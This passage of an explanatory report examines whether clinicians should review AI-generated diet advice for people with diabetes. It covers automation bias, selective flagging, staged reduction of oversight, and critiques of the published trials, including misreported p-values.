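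No group worked without AI, so part of that gap may reflect the loss of good advice. A separate study of 223 health professionals did measure their accuracy without AI, and wrong AI advice pushed it below that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which describes that study, adds that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to check. Reviewers may therefore defer more on menus, because they can't add up the carbohydrate in nine foods at a glance.

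In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary practice, an analysis could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying. But the analysis tested for general differences between the notes, so it can't show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

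### Why a better model can make review worse

A nurse may have approved 2,000 plans and found only small faults, such as too much oil or a dull lunch. The next plan is for a man with kidney disease, and it includes spinach, avocado and a potassium-based salt substitute. His latest blood potassium, shown on another screen, is already high at 5.8 mmol/L. She may not check it, because the menu looks like many she was right to approve and opening the other screen rarely changes anything.

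Suppose a model writes five dangerous messages among the clinic's 500 each day. The nurse, who finds errors regularly, catches 90% of the dangerous messages, so one reaches a patient every two days. The clinic then buys a model that writes only one dangerous message every two days. If the nurse has become less alert and now catches half, one reaches a patient every four days. The new model reduces the number of dangerous messages written by 90%, but the number reaching patients falls by only 50%.

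A clinic can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing test plans with known errors into the plans they review. The software blocks the test plans from reaching patients. Without such a test, a month with no rejected plans could mean that the model's plans were safe or that the nurse had stopped checking them.

### The case against reading every message

Some clinicians argue that routine checking defeats the purpose of automation. If a clinic uses a diet service because it has too few staff, a system that needs one and a half extra nurses for 500 patients only shifts the shortage from giving advice to checking it. Those 58 hours a week come to seven minutes per patient, enough for a half-hour phone call with each one every month. A clinic would have to show that reading menus does more good than making those calls.

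*Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* argues for insulin pumps that adjust their own doses. In one trial, such pumps raised the share of time people spent in their target glucose range from 61% to 71% without increasing severe hypoglycaemia. For people with stable type 1 diabetes, the article proposes that clinicians do less routine adjustment and instead teach, hold structured reviews and respond to events such as pregnancy, illness, repeated hypoglycaemia or a technical failure.

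The argument is weaker for diet texts. A pump gets new glucose readings throughout the day and can reduce insulin when glucose falls. A diet program can't undo a meal, and it may never receive data on whether the person ate it. The pumps' record also comes from trials of finished devices, whereas the Texas team retrained its model every week.

Clinics can also reduce the work by sending fewer new plans. A dietitian who took three minutes to approve a week of menus for each of 500 patients would need 25 hours a week instead of 58. Or the dietitian could approve a stock of menus once, as the Texas staff wrote their lines of encouragement in advance, and let the software choose among them. The software could still send a sound menu to the wrong person, such as a ketogenic menu to someone who has just started an SGLT2 inhibitor.

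### A lookup table instead of nurse scores

Faruqui and colleagues propose a lookup table for which nurses would set the penalties once instead of scoring each suggestion. The table would treat the same forecast the same way every morning, and nurses could inspect and correct it as a whole.

Using a table to do the scoring would save little time by itself, because a nurse who approves every message still has to read the finished menu. The clinic would save much more time by also removing the nurse, but then nobody would notice what the table leaves out, such as an allergy, a new drug or vomiting since yesterday. The table also scores only the forecast, so it can't detect when the forecast is wrong.

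The team's second proposal is riskier. They suggest fitting an approximate linear function to the table to cover values that nurses have not scored. Both low and high glucose are dangerous, and a straight line can't rise at both low and high values.

Suppose the line passes through a penalty of 10 at 135 mg/dL and 100 at 160 mg/dL. It rises by 3.6 for each mg/dL:

penalty = 10 + 3.6 × (glucose − 135)

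At a predicted glucose of 50 mg/dL, the penalty is 10 − 306 = −296. The optimiser looks for the lowest value, so a negative penalty would favour a plan expected to cause severe hypoglycaemia. Raising every negative penalty to 1, the lowest score a nurse could give, would still favour the lower forecast, because the printed formula multiplies the penalty by the predicted glucose. A forecast of 50 gives 1 × 50 = 50, while a forecast of 140 gives 28 × 140 = 3,920.

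A developer could avoid the fault by using one line for high glucose and another for low glucose, or by making 70 mg/dL a hard limit on the forecast. Either way, someone should test the function at dangerous values before any patient depends on it.

### Sending experts the cases with conflicting guidelines

Another way to save time is to reserve the dietitian for patients whose illnesses require different diets. Göz and colleagues' results partly support this, since most of the stronger models' safety-critical answers concerned patients with kidney disease. No published trial appears to have tested this approach with real diet messages.

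Selective review can be as safe as reading every message, depending on how accurately the software flags dangerous messages and how attentive the nurse stays. Suppose again that five of the day's 500 messages are dangerous, and the software flags 50 messages, including four of the five. About one in 12 flagged messages is dangerous, which gives the nurse a reason to read them closely. If she catches 95% of the dangerous messages she sees, about 1.2 a day get through, including the one the software didn't flag. A nurse who reads all 500 and catches 75% of the dangerous ones lets through about the same number. If she catches 90%, only 0.5 a day get through, and full review is clearly safer.

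Missed errors would mostly be in plans for patients whose cases seem simple. A person with type 2 diabetes and no other recorded illness has no conflicting guidelines to trigger a review, so no clinician would see that their 1,800 kcal menu adds up to only 1,200. Checking the menu against a food database can catch that error, but not a conflict with an illness missing from the clinic's records.

Flags can also come from other AI models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, including three where the advice contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three different LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half. Because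 the trial tested both cues together, the traffic light may account for only part of the improvement. The light would also show green for any error that all three models shared, and the physician might then check less carefully than with no light.

A clinic has to read some unflagged messages to find out what its flagging rule misses. If one of 450 unflagged messages each day is dangerous, a random daily sample of ten would catch a dangerous message about once every 45 days. That is too rarely to protect individual patients, but over a year it would show whether the rule had a gap.

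### Reducing oversight in stages

Researchers have gone furthest with this approach in insulin dosing. At the American Diabetes Association's 2026 meeting, diabetes specialist Revital Nimri described an analysis of several studies in which physicians gradually gave up oversight of an AI's dose changes while automatic safeguards checked for signs of harm. Glucose control improved, according to AJMC. The conference report doesn't include the number of patients, the rule for moving from one stage to the next, or how often the safeguards intervened, so a diet service can't copy the method from it.

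Other work suggests the same. *Artificial intelligence-driven therapeutics for disease modification in type 1 diabetes* cites ADVICE4U, a randomised trial in which automated dose changes every three weeks worked about as well as changes made by specialist physicians. *Algor-Ethics in Diabetes Care* describes d-Nav, a system that adjusts insulin from glucose patterns, so a physician is needed less often. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, reports a trend towards more automation within limits that clinicians set, but describes the evidence as preliminary.

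Nimri also reported that clinicians accepted up to 97% of an AI's insulin recommendations. A rate this high could mean that the advice was excellent or that the clinicians had stopped checking it. It justifies moving to the next stage, with less oversight, only if someone has independently judged a sample of the accepted advice.

A diet service could start by having clinicians approve every message, then have them check only flagged messages and a random sample, and return to full review after any serious error. It is hard to know when there is enough evidence to reduce review. If reviewers find no dangerous message among the first *n*, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The Texas trial sent about 900 messages. Even if all of them had been safe, the true rate could have been as high as one in 300, or between one and two dangerous messages a day for a clinic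 with 500 patients.

To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would need about 30,000 messages without a dangerous one, which would take 60 days at that clinic. The calculation assumes that they catch every dangerous message and that each message is an independent test. But the same patient gets similar plans day after day, so 30,000 messages to 500 people provide less evidence than 30,000 messages to different people. If the developers retrained the model weekly, it would also change eight times in those 60 days, so much of the evidence would concern versions no longer in use.

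The safeguards must also measure the harm that the advice could cause. An insulin system can monitor glucose, because too much insulin lowers it within hours. A glucose alarm on a ketogenic diet service could miss ketoacidosis in someone on an SGLT2 inhibitor. Potassium is harder to track, since patients can't monitor it at home as they do glucose, and a clinic may not have a new result for months. Clinics have no automatic signal to replace the reviewer for patients with these risks, so their plans should stay at the first stage.

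## Does expert review improve patients' health?

A trial could test whether expert review improves patients' health by sending two groups the same AI diet advice and having a clinician check it for only one group. No published trial in people with diabetes appears to have done this. In existing trials, the AI came with coaches, sensors or drug changes, or the researchers compared AI with human care. Some newer systems haven't reached patients. The test of *AIDCare*, a platform on which clinicians can inspect and adjust AI diet advice, recruited no patients.

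### An app with and without a dietitian

A 48-week trial at three hospitals in Seoul, in overweight adults with type 2 diabetes, came closest to isolating the effect of expert review. *Validation of the effectiveness of a digital integrated healthcare platform* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan for the trial. One group received routine care. A second used an app that identified the foods in meal photos and collected readings from a glucose meter, a scale and other devices. A third used the same app and also got a weekly text from a dietitian, who could send a warning, a short lesson, encouragement or a check on earlier advice.

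The results appeared in 2023 as *An integrated digital healthcare platform for diabetes management with AI-based dietary management*.

| Group | Patients | HbA1c change at 24 weeks | HbA1c change at 48 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 99 | −0.06 points | +0.07 points |
| App alone | 97 | −0.32 points | −0.28 points |
| App with staff feedback | 98 | −0.49 points | −0.44 points |

HbA1c fell by 0.17 points more with staff feedback than with the app alone at 24 weeks, and by 0.16 points more at 48 weeks. The abstract compares each app group only with routine care. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 95% confidence range of 0.01 to 0.33 points for the extra improvement at 24 weeks. At 48 weeks the range just includes zero. Both ranges would be wider if some patients missed their blood tests.

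Even a clear difference would not have shown that expert review helps, because the dietitians had no AI recommendations to review. The AI in this trial recorded what people ate, and the dietitians wrote the advice. The feedback group also wore a continuous glucose monitor for one week every three months and had staff to help set up the app. The trial excluded people on insulin, so it left out many of the patients whom a reviewer might protect from hypoglycaemia.

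The extra improvement may have come from regular contact with a professional. Yu, Lee and colleagues, in *Clinical Impact of Personalized Physician's Education and Remote Feedback*, tested such contact without AI advice in another Seoul hospital. Physicians looked at patients' uploaded glucose readings and sent tailored advice every two to three weeks for three months. Average HbA1c fell from 8.3% to 7.8%, then tended to rise once the feedback stopped. In the comparison group it fell from 8.0% to 7.8%. Part of the feedback group's larger fall may have come from its higher starting level, because high readings usually drift back towards the average.

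The physicians in that trial spent about 23 minutes educating each patient over the three months. Spending one minute a day reviewing each patient's message would take 90 minutes per patient over the same period.

### What the Texas trial found

The Texas trial followed 20 people with type 2 diabetes, whose average age was 57. For three months, they all kept to a ketogenic or low-fat diet and recorded their food, activity, weight and glucose. The researchers then randomly assigned ten of them to receive the daily AI messages for another three months and ten to receive none.

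The people who received the messages lost 5.871 lb on average and the others lost 3.574 lb, a difference of about 2.3 lb. Faruqui and colleagues report three p-values for weight. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| Test | Question it answers | p-value |
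|---|---|---|
| Time | Did weight change during the study, taking both groups together? | 0.00000005 |
| Group | Did the groups' average weights differ across the whole study? | 0.310 |
| Interaction | Did weight change more in one group than in the other? | 0.423 |

The trial shows no clear difference between the groups. Only the interaction test can show whether the messages helped, and its p-value was 0.423. This means that if the messages had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 42% of such trials.

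The paper nevertheless states that "the intervention effect was significant", citing the p-value for time. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Digital Twin to Extend Virtual Precision Diabetes Care Between Visits*, the 2026 preprint, makes a stronger claim in its abstract, reporting a significant loss "compared with the control group", with a p-value below 0.0001. The average losses are identical to those in the 2024 paper, so this p-value is almost certainly the one for time, presented as if it were for the difference between groups.

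To see the error, suppose 20 people have colds and ten of them drink herbal tea every day. After a week, symptom scores have fallen by 6 points among the tea drinkers and by 5 among the others. The p-value for change over time is tiny because nearly everyone is better, but colds get better without tea. The tea can account for at most the 1-point difference between the groups, which could easily be chance with ten people in each.

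The Texas participants were also on a diet, weighed themselves daily and took weekly online lessons for the first three months, all of which could have helped them lose weight. In the larger trial they came from, Du and colleagues found significant weight loss on both diets at three months, before the AI messages began.

The messages might still have helped. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the interaction p-value, runs from 3.6 lb less weight loss with the messages to 8.2 lb more, assuming one weight before and one after for each person. A trial would need nearly 120 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.3 lb.

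That assumption is probably too simple, because it would give a p-value for time of about 0.003. The published value is far smaller, which suggests that the analysis used many weights from each person. Faruqui and colleagues don't report how many, or how they accounted for a person's weight changing little from one day to the next.

The other results are weaker still. Daily steps recovered from the fourth month in the group that received messages while they kept falling in the other group, but the paper includes no statistical test of the difference. Glucose didn't change significantly in either group (p = 0.661). The researchers describe this as maintaining glucose, but the lack of a significant change in 20 people is poor evidence that it was stable. The paper doesn't compare HbA1c between the groups or count episodes of hypoglycaemia, ketoacidosis or other harm.

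### Inconsistencies in the Texas reports

The 2024 paper gives average starting weights of 97.35 "lbs" for the people who received messages and 92.29 "lbs" for the others. The trial enrolled only people with a body mass index of at least 25, which an adult weighing 97 lb would have only at a height of 4 ft 4 in or less. The figures make sense as kilograms (about 215 and 203 lb), the unit used in Du and colleagues' protocol.

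The weight losses may also be reported in the wrong unit. If 5.871 is in pounds, the group lost 2.7% of its weight. If it is in kilograms, the group lost 6.0%, or nearly 13 lb, and the difference between the groups was 5.1 lb. The p-values would be the same in either unit.

One sentence in the paper also mislabels the groups, attributing the smaller loss to the "non-AI group" and the larger one to the "control group", though both names refer to the same ten people. The abstract shows that the people who received the messages lost more.

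It is also uncertain when participants lost the weight. Shiyu Li told LSU that the losses occurred over three months, and the preprint's abstract places them in the message period. The 2024 paper measures them from "baseline", which could mean the start of the six-month study. In that case, participants lost some of the weight before the first message.

Four people who received messages reached their assigned weight goals, as did two who received none. The largest weight losses in the two groups were 14.82% and 8.36%, respectively, so the goals these six people met must have been below the printed 20%. The team hasn't published the assigned goals. Even if the goals were sensible, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 63% of the time.

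Faruqui and colleagues also don't explain how they chose their 20 participants from the larger trial. Du and colleagues planned to enrol 30 people with type 2 diabetes in that trial, while the later papers report 40. More than a quarter of the trial's participants had dropped out by three months. If the team chose from those who remained, the results describe people who had already stuck with a demanding programme.

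The copy of the trial's registration on CenterWatch, a clinical trial listing site, lists the two diets as treatments and has no separate group for AI messages. Readers therefore can't use it to check whether the researchers chose weight in advance as the main measure of the messages' effect.

Accounts conflict on whether the control group received feedback, which affects the whole comparison. Faruqui and colleagues write that these people received no feedback messages, but Li told LSU that they received "human-written feedback". Li's account is consistent with the protocol, under which everyone was to receive weekly personalised feedback, and Du and colleagues confirm in their 2025 report that both diet groups received it.

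If Li is right, the trial compared daily AI messages with human messages that were probably less frequent, so any benefit could have come from sending messages more often. In both accounts, staff supervised the AI advice for everyone who received it, so the trial can't show what their review added.

### Twin Health's programme

In *Type 2 Diabetes Pharmacotherapy De-Escalation Through AI-Enabled Lifestyle Modifications* (2025), Pantalone, Xiao and colleagues report far stronger results for a commercial digital-twin programme. They randomly assigned 150 adults with type 2 diabetes and a body mass index of at least 27 to a year of either Twin Health's system (100 people) or usual care (50). The main goal was an HbA1c below 6.5% without any diabetes drug except metformin.

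| Result at 12 months | Twin Health | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the main goal | 71.0% | 2.4% |
| Average change in HbA1c | −1.3 points | −0.3 points |
| Average change in weight | −8.6% | −4.6% |

These differences are too large to attribute to chance. The confidence interval for the main result was 60 to 80% with Twin Health and 0.5 to 12% with usual care. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how many people reached the target without taking any diabetes drug, including metformin.

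The app predicted how each person's glucose would respond to particular foods and coloured them green, orange or red. People could scan a product's barcode in a shop to see its colour. They could eat until they were full. According to Cleveland Clinic, whose researchers led the trial, the programme also included a continuous glucose monitor, a smart watch, a scale and a blood pressure meter. Human coaches chatted with participants every day for the first ten days and as needed after that, and held six video calls over the year. Licensed clinicians supervised changes to participants' drugs.

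The drug changes make the main result hard to interpret. Someone in usual care with an HbA1c of 6.3% who still took semaglutide would have missed the goal, even with excellent glucose control. Clinicians in the Twin Health group were trying to take patients off such drugs. The share of that group taking GLP-1 drugs like semaglutide fell from 41% to 6%, and the share taking SGLT2 inhibitors fell from 27% to 1%. The 1-point difference in average HbA1c is better evidence of improved health, because it appeared even though the Twin Health group took fewer drugs.

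No one in the trial used the app without help from the coaches and clinicians, or got their help without the app, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from the AI, the coaching, the sensors or the drug changes. The coaches added their own recommendations, but Cleveland Clinic doesn't describe anyone approving the app's food colours before patients saw them.

The trial took place at a single health centre in Ohio, which limits how far its results apply elsewhere. Twin Health also had a stake in the results. *Use of Digital Twin Technology Enabled Significant HbA1c Reduction and Medication Tapering* (Halsey, 2025) identifies Lisa Shah, who co-wrote the trial paper, as the company's chief medical officer. Shah said in an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *Using 'Digital Twins' to Address Chronic Metabolic Conditions* that the company was growing rapidly with health plans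 and employers. Neither the trial paper's abstract nor Cleveland Clinic's account of the trial names its funder. An independent trial would be more convincing, though none of this makes the results wrong.

*One-year outcomes of a digital twin intervention for type 2 diabetes* (2024), a larger study of Twin Health's customers, reports that HbA1c fell by an average of 1.8 points among 1,853 people who completed a year. The study had no comparison group, and some of these people would have improved anyway, because people often join such a programme when their glucose is unusually high. It also included only people with adequate kidney function, while current language models make most of their dangerous errors in cases of kidney disease.

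### AI compared with doctors and human coaches

Trials that compare AI with professionals show whether AI can match their average results. In the six-month insulin trial that AJMC describes, AI recommendations controlled glucose about as well as physicians' recommendations. Judging by the article's reference list, this was Advice4U Pro, which tested automated changes to insulin pump settings in children and adolescents with type 1 diabetes.

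This is evidence that a doctor doesn't have to work out every dose. It is weaker evidence against review, because clinicians may still have approved the AI's changes. Even at the highest acceptance rate Revital Nimri reported, 97%, clinicians rejected some advice. If each patient gets a new recommendation every three weeks, a 3% rejection rate means clinicians reject about one recommendation for every four patients over six months. Average glucose would look much the same whether those rejections were trivial disagreements or stopped the most dangerous doses of the trial.

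Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, compared referral to a fully automated AI diabetes prevention programme with referral to a human-led one. The 368 participants had prediabetes, meaning their glucose was above normal but below the level for diabetes (Jennings, 2025, *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Intervention Matches Human Coaching*). The main outcome combined targets for weight loss, HbA1c and physical activity.

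The AI programme was noninferior, meaning its results were not worse than the human programme's by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. The US National Institutes of Health funded the trial, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). The app's maker, Sweetch Health, and the human programmes were paid for their services, according to Medical Dialogues' *AI-powered diabetes prevention program shows similar benefits to those led by people*.

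This trial gives the strongest reason of any reviewed here to doubt that every user needs a professional. In a randomised comparison, an automated programme achieved average results similar to those of a human programme, and it could reach people who have no human programme nearby. A health service could reasonably offer an automated programme to low-risk adults who want to lose some weight and walk more.

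The trial's result is hard to apply to people who already have diabetes, because the trial didn't include most of the dangers that clinician review is meant to catch. People with prediabetes seldom take insulin or a sulfonylurea, so a smaller dinner is unlikely to cause them severe hypoglycaemia. A programme that encourages walking and modest weight loss also carries less risk than one that prescribes 30 g of net carbohydrate a day.

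Patients may also value human involvement for reasons other than error checking. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching* reports that participants in follow-up work from the same trial preferred human contact, and it suggests adding more social accountability to future AI programmes. A nurse who silently approves a text message and never meets the patient would not provide that contact.

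### A chatbot that people liked but that didn't improve their diets

Reviewers often rate how good a message looks, but a better-looking message may not change what people eat. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, tested this in a seven-week randomised trial that wasn't about diabetes. The 81 people who completed it logged their meals in an app and used a chatbot that commented on their food diaries.

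One group used a chatbot that filled in fixed templates. For a second group, an LLM reworded the templates for variety. A third group got the reworded messages and could also describe a problem, such as eating more when stressed, and receive support from an LLM. The researchers had trained that model on about 100,000 supportive replies that experts had annotated.

In a separate test, 20 people compared the original and reworded messages and preferred the reworded ones about 65% of the time. The diet results did not match this preference. The table shows how many percentage points closer people came to their personal goals between the first week and the last. A negative number means they moved further away.

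| Chatbot | Energy | Carbohydrate | Protein | Fat | Sodium | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Reworded by an LLM | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.6 | −1.4 | −9.1 | −0.3 |
| Reworded, with LLM support | 3.3 | 6.3 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 7.5 | −3.2 |

The group with every LLM feature improved most on energy, carbohydrate and sodium, but did worst on protein and sugar. Li and colleagues compared each pair of groups on all six measures, which makes 18 comparisons. Only one had a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. It favoured LLM support over rewording alone for carbohydrate. Neither LLM group did significantly better than the group with templates.

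The trial used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and newer models might do better. It had fewer than 30 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest benefit. Still, approval ratings did not predict a change in diet in this trial, so a clinic can't assume that meals dietitians rate higher, such as MetaPlate's revised meals, will improve patients' health.

The trial gives little direct evidence for or against clinician review, because no professional checked the messages in any group. It suggests that adding expert-approved wording is not enough. Any benefit to patients from review may come from removing the occasional dangerous plan, an effect that a seven-week trial measuring average diets would be unlikely to detect.

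### Average results and rare harms

If review prevented two cases of ketoacidosis among 1,000 patients who received AI diet advice for a year, those two patients would benefit greatly, but the group's average HbA1c and weight would barely change. Review could also lower average HbA1c without preventing ketoacidosis. For example, a dietitian might make the meals more appealing, so that more patients follow the plan, but overlook that one of them has started an SGLT2 inhibitor, which raises the risk of ketoacidosis.

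A trial needs far more patients to detect a change in rare harms than a change in an average. Park and colleagues calculated that 78 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.3 points in HbA1c. For a harm that either happens to a patient or doesn't, the usual approximation is:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of patients harmed without review and p₂ is the share harmed with it. The 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. If review cuts the share harmed from 1% to 0.5%, the trial needs about 4,700 patients per group.

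The table assumes a one-year trial in which review halves the harm and nobody drops out.

| Harmed without review | Harmed with review | Total patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 400 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9,300 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 18,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 94,000 |

The 0.5% figure in the table is close to the upper estimate for ketoacidosis among people with type 2 diabetes who take SGLT2 inhibitors. A trial studying ketoacidosis at that rate would need over 900 times as many patients as the Texas trial. Mild hypoglycaemia in people on insulin is much more common, so a trial could study it with hundreds or a few thousand patients.

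Researchers could get an earlier answer by counting dangerous messages instead of injuries. They would save every message sent to patients, with and without review, and have dietitians grade them without knowing which group they came from. If 1% of unreviewed messages were dangerous and review caught 90% of those, about 1,100 messages per group would be enough to show the difference. The study would need more than that, because one patient's messages resemble each other and the same error can recur for weeks.

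This measure is also imperfect, because a patient may ignore a dangerous menu or be harmed by one that the graders considered safe. But it would at least show whether reviewers stop bad advice, which the Texas reports don't.

### A trial that would isolate review

A trial of clinician review would need to use the same model, limits, devices and message schedule in both groups. Software would check every plan against the hard limits. In one group the plan would then go straight to the patient, while in the other a clinician would decide whether to release, change or stop it. The trial would compare changes in HbA1c or weight between the groups, an interaction test that the Texas preprint does not include.

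Review often brings extra contact, because a nurse who spots a problem may phone the patient. Four groups could separate the effect of checking from the effect of contact:

| | No regular calls | Regular calls from staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic checks only** | AI messages alone | AI messages and human support |
| **Clinician approves each message** | Reviewed AI messages | Reviewed AI messages and human support |

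The trial would measure the effect of review by comparing the two rows and the effect of human contact by comparing the two columns. It would need about 400 patients in total to detect a 0.17-point drop in HbA1c from review, the same size as the extra improvement with staff feedback in Seoul. This estimate assumes that review works equally well with and without the calls. The trial would need over 1,100 patients to show that skipping review raises HbA1c by no more than 0.1 points.

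Researchers comparing reviewed with unreviewed advice would have to keep the model fixed or train a separate copy for each group. In the Texas trial, staff ratings went back to the optimiser. If the two groups shared a system like that, the reviewers' corrections could improve everyone's advice and hide the benefit of review.

Patients also shouldn't know which group they are in, because they may follow a plan more closely if they believe a nurse has approved it. That belief could help patients in an ordinary clinic, but this benefit is separate from catching errors, and a clinic that dropped the review could not honestly keep telling patients that a nurse had approved their plans.

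The hardest decision in designing a trial is whom to enrol. It may be unethical to send unreviewed ketogenic plans to people who take insulin or have kidney disease. Excluding them would make the trial safer but would also remove the patients most likely to benefit from review. A finding of "no difference" would then apply only to people at low risk.

One compromise is to have clinicians also read the unreviewed group's messages, but step in only when a plan is immediately dangerous. The trial would then measure the value of the reviewers' smaller corrections, and researchers could count how often clinicians had to step in.
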